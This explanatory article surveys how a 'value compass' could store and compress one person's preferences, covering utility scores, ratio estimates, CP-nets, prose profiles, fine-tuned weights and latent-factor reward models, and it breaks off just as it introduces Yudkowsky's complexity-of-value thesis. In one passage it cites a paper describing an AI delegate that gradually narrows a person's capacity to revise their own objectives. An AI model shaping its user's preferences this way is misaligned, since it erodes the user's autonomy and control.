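# Value compasses: modelling one person's many preferences

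## What a value compass is and what it is for

A value compass is a computer system that stores many of one person's preferences and values and uses them to predict what that person would choose or approve of in situations they have not yet faced. Some versions only make predictions, while others also recommend an option or act on the prediction by buying, booking or replying in the person's name. No established product or research field has this name in this sense, but most of the parts exist. Psychologists have long had questionnaires about values, online shops have recommender systems, and AI developers have methods for adjusting large language models (the programs that generate text for chatbots) to people's preferences.

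The simplest input to a value compass is a person's answers to a questionnaire. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, 121 participants completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, rating 21 items from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The researchers used the scores to decide which option in a dilemma each participant's values favoured. A person can also make sample choices for the system to work from. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that chose for people based on such choices with agents that worked from written instructions. Or the system can use existing records, as in *Behavior2Value* (2026), in which language models must measure consumers' values from their behaviour in online shops.

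A system may store its model of a person's preferences as a list of weights, a score for every item, or a piece of prose. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses prose. Its method compresses examples of a person's ratings into a description of their values, and a model then estimates the person's ratings from that description. The descriptions kept about 70% of the useful information in the examples.

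*ValuePilot* (2025) tests the whole process on a small scale, from value ratings to predicted choices. Forty people rated how much six values (curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness) mattered in their daily lives, each from 0 to 1, and could then adjust the ratings. The system has to predict from those six numbers how the person would rank the possible actions in 11 household scenarios. Participants had instructions to let their stated values guide their rankings, which probably makes any such system look more accurate than it would be in daily life, where people have no such instructions.

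### Ana and the basic terms

Ana, an invented person, has a much larger compass, with 5,000 items. An item can be any outcome, action, object or principle that the compass can rank. Hers include dishes and groceries, jobs and working hours, privacy settings on her phone, charities she might give to, and principles such as telling a friend an unwelcome truth. Five thousand items make 5,000 × 4,999 / 2 = 12,497,500 pairs. Ana will never compare more than a small fraction of them, so nearly everything in her compass has to be an estimate.

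| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A person's ranking of one option over another, in a given context and at a given time | On a weekday evening Ana would rather have lentil soup than pizza |
| Value | A lasting consideration that a person uses to form and judge preferences | Ana cares about her health |
| Pairwise comparison | A single judgement that one item is better than another, sometimes with a statement of how much better | Of two job offers, Ana picks the one nearer home and adds "by a lot" |
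| Utility function | An assignment of one number to each item, so that a higher number means more preferred | Soup 7.1, pizza 6.4 |
| Reward model | A learned program that gives an output a score for how well it fits someone's preferences | Of two draft emails to Ana's landlord, the program gives the politer one the higher score |

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) describes values as more general and abstract than goals or preferences. In a particular situation, values give rise to goals, and preferences are a person's priorities among the options, given those values and goals. It is hard to work back from a preference to the value behind it. Ana may prefer soup out of concern for her health or out of thrift, and her preference alone does not reveal which.

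A score shows how much a person prioritises a value only in comparison with the same person's other scores. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants gave hedonism, the value of pleasure, an average of 4.31 out of 6. When the researchers subtracted each person's own average across all 21 items, hedonism came out at −0.12, slightly below the typical value. A compass is also useful only to the extent that it improves on guesses made without any information about the person. In the same study, 107 of the 121 participants ranked concern for others above achievement and power, so a program with no information about a participant could have guessed that ordering and been right 88% of the time.

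### Two other uses of the name

Two research projects already use the name, and both measure something else. Microsoft Research Asia's *Value Compass* project studies what values AI models have, what values they should adopt, and how developers can align them with human values that differ between cultures and change over time. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's best-known product, a public website that scores 33 language models on 27 dimensions of value. Visitors can set personal weights on the dimensions to see which of these finished models fits them best, which is as close as the project comes to modelling one person. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) compares choosing a model in this way to buying a suit off the rack, and a model that adapts to its user to a bespoke suit.

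The second project, *ValueCompass*, is a framework for comparing people with language models. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) presented 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory to 112 people and five language models, in four settings (healthcare, education, co-writing and public services) and seven countries. The best model scored 0.529 out of a maximum of 1 for agreement with the human answers. People often endorsed national security, for instance, while the models largely rejected it. Respondents said how far AI assistants should align with each value, not what they themselves wanted in life, and the analysis used averages. There were about four people for each of the 28 combinations of setting and country.

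The technique for measuring AI models' preferences can also be used on people. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, runs a dashboard that asks AI models to choose between two options at a time, across thousands of pairs, and builds a single ranking from the choices. Ana's compass would need much the same procedure, but she wouldn't have the patience to answer a thousand questions.

### Four things a compass might track

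Whether a value compass ranks an item correctly depends on whether it is meant to capture what a person does, what she says she prefers, what she would endorse after reflection, or what is good for her. Suppose one of Ana's items is an afternoon bag of crisps at her desk. She buys one most days, but on a questionnaire she says she would rather have fruit. If she spent an hour thinking it over with the facts about salt, she would settle on crisps every Friday, without guilt. Her doctor, who treats her for high blood pressure, would want her to give them up.

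*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) is the standard source for this distinction. It distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interest or well-being, and values. Instructions and intentions correspond to what Ana says, and the next three match the rest of the crisps example, roughly in order. Gabriel uses "values" to mean what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. That target matters for Ana's compass whenever her choices affect other people.

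Ana's behaviour is the easiest thing to observe. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" preferences, and Gabriel grants that they have real advantages, because the system can access the data and respond in real time. But behaviour only shows how a person chose in situations they have faced, so it helps little with emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. And someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want little, so a compass built on their choices would keep offering them little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient for aligning AI systems.

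Ana's answer is at least deliberate, but such answers are only loosely linked to later judgements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) analysed data on 1,396 people who first stated how much seven attributes of chatbot responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People who prized an attribute favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on textual measures meant to stand in for the attribute. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, agents that learned from people's choices served them better than agents that followed their written statements, apparently because people struggle to put preferences into words. Many participants could not tell which agent suited them better and delegated to the less accurate one.

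What Ana would endorse after reflection is close to what Gabriel calls informed preferences, the ones she would have if she were rational and knew the facts. Using these as the target removes errors that come from bad information or poor reasoning. But the system can't observe them directly, so it has to correct Ana's actual preferences, and somebody has to design the method of correction. Gabriel adds an objection from David Hume, that someone could have full information, reason flawlessly and still have any aim, including a harmful one.

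What Ana prefers can also differ from what is good for her. Gabriel lists physical health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth among the usual ingredients of well-being, and thinks that people disagree about them less than about most moral questions. That seems right about the list itself, but it is doubtful that people agree as much on how to apply it, since health and autonomy are both on it and they conflict over the crisps. The gap between satisfying a preference and doing a person good may also widen once a machine helps form the preference. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI delegate, an agent that makes choices in a person's name, which acts on a stated objective while gradually narrowing the person's capacity to revise it. If Ana's delegate orders the crisps so smoothly that she stops thinking about whether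 she wants them, it is satisfying a preference that it helped to form.

### How researchers blur the distinctions

Much of the research on aligning AI with human values overlooks these differences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on the subject using a fixed list of questions. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% started from principles. Many used "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. About 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

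Some of these percentages are more reliable than others. Two annotators read each paper, and they agreed 85.5% of the time on whether it relied on preferences or on principles. They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether it defined values at all, which was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The heavy reliance on preferences is also partly to be expected, because Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers closely tied to training on human feedback and drew the rest of the sample from work that cites them.

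They also did not count the four targets separately. Their category of "revealed preferences" includes the verdicts of paid raters who compare two chatbot responses, which are arguably closer to what people say than to what they do. The review therefore establishes that researchers substitute preferences for values, but leaves open how often they confuse other targets, such as behaviour and considered judgement. Other evidence suggests that researchers do confuse targets. McKinlay and colleagues, who assembled 172 papers using a different method, also found values, goals and preferences used interchangeably as targets, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes Gabriel's six targets as "often confused in the AI literature".

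### Why people want one

The most common complaint behind value compasses is that developers average people's feedback. They usually collect comparisons from a group of raters, fit one reward model to all of them, and adjust the language model to score higher. Kirk and colleagues put the usual number of raters at fewer than 100, for products with hundreds of millions of users. Averaging would still be a problem if the raters were a perfect sample of the public. Suppose there are ten independent questions of taste, and 60% of people fall on one side of each. A model that always follows the majority would suit only about six people in a thousand on all ten (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). The result also depends on how the developer combines the answers. When OpenAI released a set of scoring guides written by members of the public, it cautioned that different populations and aggregation methods yield different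 guides and scores.

An ordinary language model estimates p(next word | words so far), the probability of each next word given the text up to that point. The remedy that Kirk and colleagues examine is to personalise the model, so that it estimates p(next word | words so far, user) instead.

The extra term may improve predictions only slightly. In the data that Chen and Zheng analysed, personal information improved the prediction of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of everyone's pooled data improved it by 1.11. Perhaps people differ less over chatbot responses than the complaint implies, or perhaps the study used the wrong sort of personal information. Ana may well differ more from her neighbours in her views on jobs and charities than in her taste in paragraphs, but this result gives no reason to assume so.

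A stronger argument probably comes from software that acts on a person's behalf. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues pointed to financial and legal advisers, built on language models, that store a client's statements and can carry out bank transactions. Gabriel argued in 2020 that a fast enough system cannot wait for continuous direction and needs to make sound decisions by default, in situations its owner never foresaw. Ana gains little from an agent that asks her to approve every step, but an agent that acts without asking needs some model of what she would have answered.

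When a patient cannot answer because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia, relatives and doctors may have to work out what the patient would have wanted. Several thousand preferences, recorded while the patient could still express them, would give relatives and doctors more evidence than memory and a form. This would also be the hardest use of a value compass to check, because nobody could ask the patient whether a prediction was right.

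Supporters of value compasses argue mainly that they would give users more ownership of the technology. A few companies set the defaults, which carry assumptions. Kirk and colleagues cite an early question-answering system that gave priority to Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A model that follows its user's own values would return some control to the user and turn the technology into "my technology". Proposals for AI guardian angels that look after one person's interests, and for personal advocates that bargain on one person's behalf, rest on the same hope. Critics of preference-based alignment doubt that preferences are the right thing to record. Kirk and colleagues do not promise that a personalised model will bring about outcomes its user would endorse on reflection, particularly if it learns from passive signals without asking the user.

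## How thousands of preferences are stored

Ana will compare only a few of her 12.5 million pairs, so her compass needs a compact record from which a program can work out the other answers. That record could be a score for each item, a set of ratios between items, rules for how one choice depends on another, a written description, or the internal settings of a language model. These formats differ in which preferences they can represent and in whether Ana could find and fix a mistake.

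### Scores fitted to comparisons

A common method estimates a utility for each item from pairwise comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical formula for ranking, turns the gap between two utilities into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of items A and B, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose Ana's lentil soup has a utility of 7.1 and her dumplings 6.0. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 0.75, so the model predicts that she will pick the soup about three times in four. Only the differences between utilities matter, so adding 10 to every utility would not change any prediction.

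The formula reduces the number of questions Ana has to answer because the odds multiply. Pizza has a utility of 6.4, so soup beats pizza at odds of about 2 to 1 and pizza beats dumplings at about 1.5 to 1. Soup must then beat dumplings at about 3 to 1, which is the same 75%, so Ana never has to compare those two directly.

A program can find the scores by starting with the same score for every item. After each answer, it raises the score of the item Ana chose and lowers the other's, moving both further when the answer was unexpected. If she picked the dumplings, which the model gave a 25% chance, the scores would move three times as far as if she had picked the soup. The program goes through her answers repeatedly until its predictions match them as closely as one score per item allows.

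In a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), a researcher who signs as Tim fitted scores of this kind to 3,302 values, close to the number in Ana's compass, but for language models instead of people. The data came from 43,960 chat questions, each giving a model the chance to express either of two values, such as "dramatic craft" or "copyright respect". An automatic grader scored how strongly the reply expressed each. Tim treated every question as a contest between its two values and fitted a separate ranking for each language model, with an extra term to allow for questions whose wording favoured one side. The questions covered at most 0.8% of the 5.4 million possible pairs.

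To test the rankings, Tim held back a random tenth of the contests, fitted the scores to the rest and predicted the missing results. He repeated this 50 times. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. So one score per value summarises some models' preferences much better than others'.

How researchers collect the comparisons probably matters as well. GPT-4o reached 63.9% in this test but 92.0% in a similar one in *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, where models chose directly between two outcomes, 20 times per pair, with the options in both orders. The items also differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, repeated direct questions seem likely to produce more consistent answers than behaviour in the middle of a conversation, and a delegate acting for Ana would mostly face the less consistent cases.

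Mazeika and colleagues also gave each of their 500 outcomes a spread as well as an average. The probability of choosing x over y then depends on the gap between the averages, divided by the combined spread:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If two items are 1 point apart and each has a spread of 0.5, the higher one wins about 92% of the time. With spreads of 2, it wins only 64% of the time. The larger spread would suit Ana's crisps, which she wants badly on some days and not at all on others.

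At ten seconds each, the 43,960 questions in Tim's data would take Ana about 122 hours.

A list of scores is easy to read, since Ana could sort it and notice that pizza is too high. But each score is used in 4,999 comparisons, so correcting one score changes thousands of predictions, including some that were right. The list also ignores context. If Ana prefers soup in winter and salad in summer, a single number for soup will be wrong for part of the year unless "soup in winter" is its own item. Tim warns that two assumptions may fail: that preferences don't depend on context, and that they are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). A single scale also can't distinguish pairs Ana has no ranking for from pairs she finds equally good. A new item has no score until Ana compares it with another item or a reward model estimates its score from its description.

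The scores also measure how reliably she picks one thing over another, not how much more she values it. She would take €101 over €100 every time, so their scores would be far apart, even though the extra euro hardly matters to her.

### Ratios and distributions

A compass can measure how much Ana cares by having her estimate how many times as valuable one item is as another. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which builds estimation tools, has worked on two ways to do this. Sempere's *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* describes the simpler one, a small web application called the utility function extractor. It shows two items at a time, and the user enters how many times as valuable the first is as the second. A sorting procedure picks the pairs, so n items need at most roughly n × log₂(n) questions, which is still about 60,000 for 5,000 items. The result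 is a scale on which a chosen reference item is worth 1.

The ratios people give are often inconsistent with each other. In Sempere's worked example, which rates research documents, document A was rated about 50 times as valuable as document B, and document C 100 times as valuable as A. C should then be worth 5,000 times as much as B, but the direct comparison gave about 1,000. The application displays such conflicts so that the user can reconsider. An earlier run with the same documents had also produced fairly different numbers.

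The gaps were larger in a later trial, in which six researchers each spent an hour or two rating 15 documents. One researcher's chain of ratings multiplied to 400, but his direct answer for the same pair was 33. A second researcher's answers gave 10 by one route and 50,000 by a different one. The six agreed fairly well on the order of the documents but much less on how far apart they were. One researcher's scale spanned about five powers of ten and another's more than twelve. In a compass built this way, Ana could probably trust the order more than the ratios, at least if she answered as quickly as they did.

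QURI's more ambitious proposal, relative value functions, deals with uncertainty. Suppose somebody estimates that an extra dollar is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life to an average person, and five dollars between 0.005 and 500 minutes. A program that treats the two estimates as independent will calculate about a one in three chance that one dollar is worth more than five, which is absurd. The uncertainty is about how money converts into health, so it affects both amounts in the same way, but separate ranges in a common unit don't record that it is shared.

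A relative value function keeps the link. It takes two items and returns a range for the ratio of their values. Ana's compass might record an hour of free time as worth €5 to €80, and two hours as worth 1.8 to 2 times one hour. The program draws a value for one hour, say €20, and multiplies it by a ratio from the second range, say 1.9, to get €38 for two hours. It then divides the second value by the first. The next draw might give €60 and €114. The ratio barely changes between draws, even though the euro values vary widely. Mathematically, this is still a utility function, with uncertain values that vary together.

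The method is compact, since four short estimates in QURI's example generate all 16 cells of a four-by-four table. Someone can also write separate functions for food and work, then join them through an item that appears in both. If Ana disagrees with an assumption, such as the value of her time, she can change one line and everything that depends on it updates.

A person whose preferences are stored as functions would have to read code to check them, and QURI expects that writing the functions will take specialised labour. A single ratio fails when an item might be worth nothing or do harm. Two people can agree that one project matters twice as much as another while disagreeing about whether both are good or both are bad. Storing two linked values instead of one ratio solves that problem. Overlap between items is harder to handle. A second gym membership is worth almost nothing to someone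 who already has one, so the function would need to compare whole bundles of items.

### Preferences that depend on other choices

Many preferences depend on another choice. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the common example of a person who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, all else being equal. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, stores such preferences. For each feature of an outcome, such as the wine at a dinner, the person names the other features that affect her preference. She then ranks the options for each setting of those features.

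A few such statements can rank many outcomes, as Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, show with a dinner of soup and wine. In Ana's version, she prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish, and red wine with meat. Those three statements put all four possible dinners in order:

1. Fish with white wine beats fish with red, because she prefers white with fish.
2. Fish with red wine beats meat with red, because she prefers fish to meat and the wine is the same.
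3. Meat with red wine beats meat with white, because she prefers red with meat.

It follows that Ana would rather have fish with the wrong wine than meat with the right one. She never said this and may disagree. If she does, her choice of dish depends on the wine and her choice of wine depends on the dish. The network then contains a loop, and the fastest methods only work on networks without loops.

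The savings grow quickly with the number of features. Ten features with two options each make 1,024 outcomes, and a full utility table needs a number for each. If Ana's preference on each feature depends only on the one before it, she needs one statement for the first feature and two for each of the other nine, or 19 in all. Boutilier and colleagues argue that people find such statements natural to make. The statements are also easy to read back and correct.

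But CP-nets have no numbers, so they often cannot settle a trade-off. If Ana prefers higher pay to lower and a short commute to a long one, the network doesn't rank a well-paid job far away against a badly paid one nearby. Finding the best outcome is fast when the network has no loops, but deciding whether one given outcome beats another is NP-hard (*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, 2009), so no known method is fast in every case. A value compass would mostly have to make these harder comparisons, because Ana usually has two or three particular options and can't choose every feature freely.

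Generalised additive utilities put numbers back while keeping the structure. They split one large utility table into smaller tables that may overlap, and add up the entries. For a dinner with a dessert, the formula might be:

u(dish, wine, dessert) = u1(dish, wine) + u2(wine, dessert)

With five dishes, four wines and six desserts, there are 120 possible dinners. The two small tables hold 5 × 4 + 4 × 6 = 44 numbers. To score a new dinner, the program looks up one number in each table and adds them. A simpler sum with a separate score for each dish, wine and dessert would need only 15 numbers, but it would give Ana the same favourite wine with every dish. Latent-factor reward models instead reduce the count by estimating hidden dimensions that account for many preferences at once.

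Each small table can be misleading on its own. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) gives an example that also applies to the dinner. Suppose the dish-and-wine table gives 10 for meat with red wine and 5 for meat with white. If someone subtracted 5 from every red entry and added 5 to every white one, then did the reverse in the wine-and-dessert table, the totals for all 120 dinners would stay the same. But the first table would now give 5 for meat with red and 10 for meat with white. If Ana checked her preferences in that table, she might change a number that wasn't wrong.

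The system also can't ask a person to rate every combination of features. Braziunas and Boutilier show that most questions can concern only a few features at a time, as long as the features that share a table with them stay at fixed settings. Their method was fast enough for live use on a problem with 26 features, which would have over 67 million combinations even if each feature had only two settings. The person still has to judge some complete outcomes to put the small tables on a common scale. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) puts the number at two per table.

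Both structures work best for items that share the same features, such as flights, flats or dinners. Most of Ana's 5,000 items, which include charities and principles about honesty, have no such common set of features. Her compass could use conditional rules within an area of life, but it would need another way to compare items from different areas.

### Text

A value profile written in prose can cover all those areas at once. Ana's profile might state that she puts her health ahead of convenience, hates waste, and would rather hear bad news early. A language model would take the profile as input along with each new case. Ana could read it in a minute and correct it by editing a sentence, although nobody can be sure in advance which predictions the edit will change.

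Prose can record slogans and passing moods as well as values, so some researchers restrict what counts as a value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because the person cares about it for its own sake.

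Klingefjord and colleagues tested the idea on 500 Americans. A GPT-4 chatbot asked them what an AI should consider when it answers a contentious question, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot turned each interview into a card that listed what the person pays attention to in such choices, and the person could edit the card until satisfied. The cards are much more specific than single words. Under "honesty", separate cards cover doubts about one's own evidence, phrasings that a listener could misread, and whether words feel true to the speaker.

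Participants then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another and judged whether those people had become wiser. These judgements produced a "moral graph" of 85 values with 100 links, each marking one value as wiser than another in a given context. For a new case, a language model describes the context, finds the cards that rank highest in similar contexts, and works out which of their criteria apply. The graph pools many people's judgements, but a personal graph could link Ana's own cards and record, for instance, that tact takes priority over frankness when a friend is grieving.

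About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, but their approval does not establish that a card predicts what its owner will choose. GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the method. A compass that stored only these cards would also miss much of what drives ordinary choices. For example, Ana's choice of where to eat depends partly on whether the restaurant is open, which is not part of her idea of a good life.

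*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the moral graph as an example of a "thick" model of value, a structured record that includes the reasons for a value and its links to other values. Its main objection to utility functions is that they record how a person ranks options but not why. A utility function can't record that somebody values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after their health to be there for their children. If a person puts career before relationships, the record looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Utility functions also represent social customs badly. People applaud a performance to express appreciation, which a number for the pleasure of clapping doesn't capture.

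Knowing the reasons for a person's preferences helps predict their choices when circumstances change. If Ana prefers soup out of thrift, she will probably switch to pizza when the price of soup triples, but if she prefers it out of concern for her health, she may not. A utility function could include price and salt content as features of the items, but Edelman and colleagues argue that encoding every justification this way would make the tables impractically large. That seems right for all of a person's preferences, but less so for a narrow area such as groceries, where a few features probably capture most of the reasons.

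Edelman and colleagues are nearly as critical of plain text. They imagine that an AI is told to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Each could count as helpful, and the instruction does not settle which one is. A profile that says Ana "cares about her health" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that she wants to live as long as possible or to have energy for the things she enjoys. More structure might resolve the ambiguity, but Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. The moral graph is not independent support for the approach, because its three creators are also core contributors to *Full-Stack Alignment*.

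### Model weights

A compass can also store Ana's preferences in a language model's weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model behaves. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of Ana's answers, messages and past choices, adjusting the weights until the output resembles hers. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small correction instead. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million entries, but a correction made by multiplying a 4,096 by 8 table by an 8 by 4,096 table needs only 65,536 numbers. Ana's compass could then be a small file that loads on top of a model she shares with millions of other people.

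Such a model can score anything someone can describe in words. The program presents two options, measures how often the model picks each, and repeats the question with the order reversed. The answer can depend on context. Ana does not have to break her life into features or write any code.

The file doesn't separate what Ana said from what the original model would have assumed about anyone. If her examples include nothing about charities, the model will still rank charities confidently, and most of that ranking will come from other people's writing. Klingefjord and colleagues make a related complaint that when developers train models on comparisons, it is very hard to trace how any one comparison affected the output. Ana could not find the weight for crisps and lower it, so she would have to add more examples and retrain the model, which might disturb preferences it had already learned correctly.

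One partial remedy is to question the model and fit a list of scores to its answers. Mazeika and colleagues use about 2N × log₂(N) comparisons for N outcomes, which comes to roughly 123,000 for Ana's 5,000 items. That is too many for her to answer herself, but feasible for software. She could then check the list for errors, although changing a score on it would not change the model. Mazeika and colleagues also report some success in training a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, and the change carried over to situations outside the training data. However, their target was a group, and a single person supplies much less data.

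### The five forms compared

A compass can use more than one form. Ana's could describe her values in a page of prose, store her preferences in areas such as travel as conditional rules, and compute scores only to compare across areas. It should also keep her original answers with their dates and contexts, because a program can rebuild the other records from them but cannot recover them from a score or a set of weights.

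| Form | What goes in | How a new case gets a score | What it cannot express | Whether the person can read and correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted scores | Pairwise comparisons | Subtract one score from the other and convert the gap to a probability | Context, strength of feeling, pairs with no ranking | Easy to read, but one correction changes thousands of predictions |
| Ratios and distributions | Estimates of how many times better one item is, with ranges | Calculate the ratio from linked estimates | Reasons; simple ratios also fail for items that may be worthless or harmful | Yes, for someone who can read code |
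| Conditional and factored structures | Rankings that depend on other features, or small tables of numbers | Apply the rules, or add one entry from each table | CP-nets leave many trade-offs open; neither suits items with no shared features | CP-nets yes; factored tables can mislead |
| Text | Descriptions of values, or cards from an interview | A language model reads the text and the case together | Exact trade-offs, and one fixed reading of a vague phrase | Easiest to read and edit, but the effects of an edit are uncertain |
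| Model weights | Answers, messages and past choices | The fine-tuned model chooses between descriptions | Which preferences came from the person and which from the original model | No, except by questioning and retraining the model |

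## How far a person's preferences can be compressed

Many of Ana's 5,000 scores are probably redundant. Someone who knew that she likes lentil soup, hates waste and cycles to work could guess dozens of her other answers. If such guesses were good enough, her compass could store only the few facts behind them. Nobody has settled whether a few dozen numbers would be enough. Most attempts to compress preferences use latent factors, or hidden dimensions.

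### Weights and loadings

In a latent-factor model, every item has a loading on each factor, which measures how much of the factor the item contains. Every person has a weight for each factor, which measures how much they care about it. A person's score for an item is the sum of weight times loading over all K factors:

score = w1 × l1 + w2 × l2 + … + wK × lK

Suppose three factors roughly correspond to healthiness, cheapness and comfort, and Ana's weights for them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Lentil soup has loadings of 8, 7 and 5, so it scores 4 + 2.1 + 1 = 7.1. Pizza, with loadings of 5, 7 and 9, scores 6.4. For a neighbour with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same loadings give soup 6.2 and pizza 7.6.

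The loadings are the same for everybody. With 20 factors, 5,000 items need 100,000 loadings, but a program can store these once for all its users and describe Ana with only 20 weights. She would also have far fewer questions to answer, because each answer helps to estimate weights that affect every item. Real factors have no labels, though, because the program finds whatever dimensions best predict the data. Ana might not recognise one as thrift or anything else.

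### Training on many people, then fitting one

A table of loadings works for a fixed list of items, but many of the things a delegate handles, such as draft emails, are new each time. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, compute the loadings from the text instead. An existing reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and a learned table converts those into a small set of basis scores, which serve as the loadings. Training then has three steps:

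1. Collect pairwise comparisons from many people, with a code that shows who made each one.
2. Adjust the table and everyone's weights together, until the Bradley-Terry formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.
3. For a newcomer, freeze the table and fit only the weights to the newcomer's few answers.

In LoRe, each person's weights on the basis scores cannot be negative and must add up to 1. LoRe therefore can't use a negative weight to represent someone who dislikes what most people enjoy, and needs a separate basis score for the opposite taste.

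Bose and colleagues tested the method on people whose answers they had not used to build the table, and compared it with a single reward model for everyone.

| Data | Newcomers | Answers from each | Accuracy of one shared model | Accuracy of LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, most varied setting | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Raters of summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
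| Chatbot users from many countries | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The results for simulated users are weak evidence about people, because each simulated user was built as a mixture of ten existing reward models and so has at most ten dimensions. The gain among the Reddit raters was only 2.4 percentage points, although it was 6.2 when the table had less training data. The result for chatbot users would be the best evidence for compression if it is correct. But four either-or answers carry at most four bits of information, so a gain of ten points is surprising. Two rival personalisation methods did worse than the shared model on the same newcomers, and Chen and Zheng found almost no gain from personal information in similar data. It would be rash to assume that four answers are enough for Ana until another group repeats the LoRe result.

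A team at Google DeepMind uses nearly the same design. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call the shared dimensions reward features, and also freeze them before fitting a newcomer's weights. They add a mathematical result about whose answers to collect. It limits how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on people in general. When there are many raters, the limit is roughly

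√(2g × (W/n + V) / m)

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of answers from each, W is how much the error varies within one person's answers, V is how much it varies between people, and g depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. More answers per person shrink only W. Even with unlimited answers from 100 people, the part that depends on V remains. If W and V are equal, 10,000 answers from 100 people give a limit about seven times as large as one answer from each of 10,000 people.

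A company that builds compasses should therefore learn its factors from as many people as possible. It needs Ana's own answers to find her weights, but the factors her compass uses to describe her will come almost entirely from other people's answers.

### The case for a short description

One argument that human values have few dimensions starts from how much data is needed to learn them. By a standard formula for learning from demonstrations, an AI might need 20 billion examples of behaviour to learn values with 1,000 dimensions, and about 200 times fewer if the values had only a handful. Supporters of the argument suspect that the brain passes its motives through a narrow bottleneck, in which case the smaller figure would apply. A bottleneck would also explain some of the inconsistency in people's choices, since a compressed signal loses detail.

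The calculation has three weaknesses. Twenty billion divided by 200 is still 100 million, far more examples than anyone could supply. The formula also calculates enough examples to guarantee success, and a learner may need far fewer. Most importantly, simple values would be easier to learn, but that is no evidence that values are simple.

Supporters cite *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* as evidence. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most, and supporters take the paper to show that a few directions capture most of the variation in preference data. Such data mostly consist of choices between chatbot responses, which may well vary in fewer ways than jobs and charities do. Supporters propose a better test: ask someone more and more questions about their values and see when the predictions stop improving.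 If a person's values have about ten dimensions, the improvement should level off at around 150 comparisons. At ten seconds each, Ana could take that test in 25 minutes.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whose start-up aims to build personal AI models, makes a bolder estimate in *Guardian Angels* that the main ways people differ, such as personality and moral values, take up "perhaps kilobits" of information. A hundred traits, each measured on a scale of about a thousand steps, would take 1,000 bits, or one kilobit. A patternless ranking of Ana's 5,000 items would take about 54,000 bits.

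Gwern offers no measurement to support the figure, which assumes that the system has an adequate way of encoding people. The estimate also covers broad traits, which may not determine Ana's opinion of a particular charity. In the same essay, Gwern complains that current chatbots imitate Gwern's writing badly, despite having a large body of published work to learn from. Gwern may be right to blame the way developers train chatbots, but the failure shows that a short description of a person, even if it exists, can be hard to extract.

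### The case against

The best-known opposing view is the thesis that value is complex. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, asks how much information an AI's goals would have to contain if the AI had to act well without learning anything further from people. His answer is a large amount, and he divides it into three claims:

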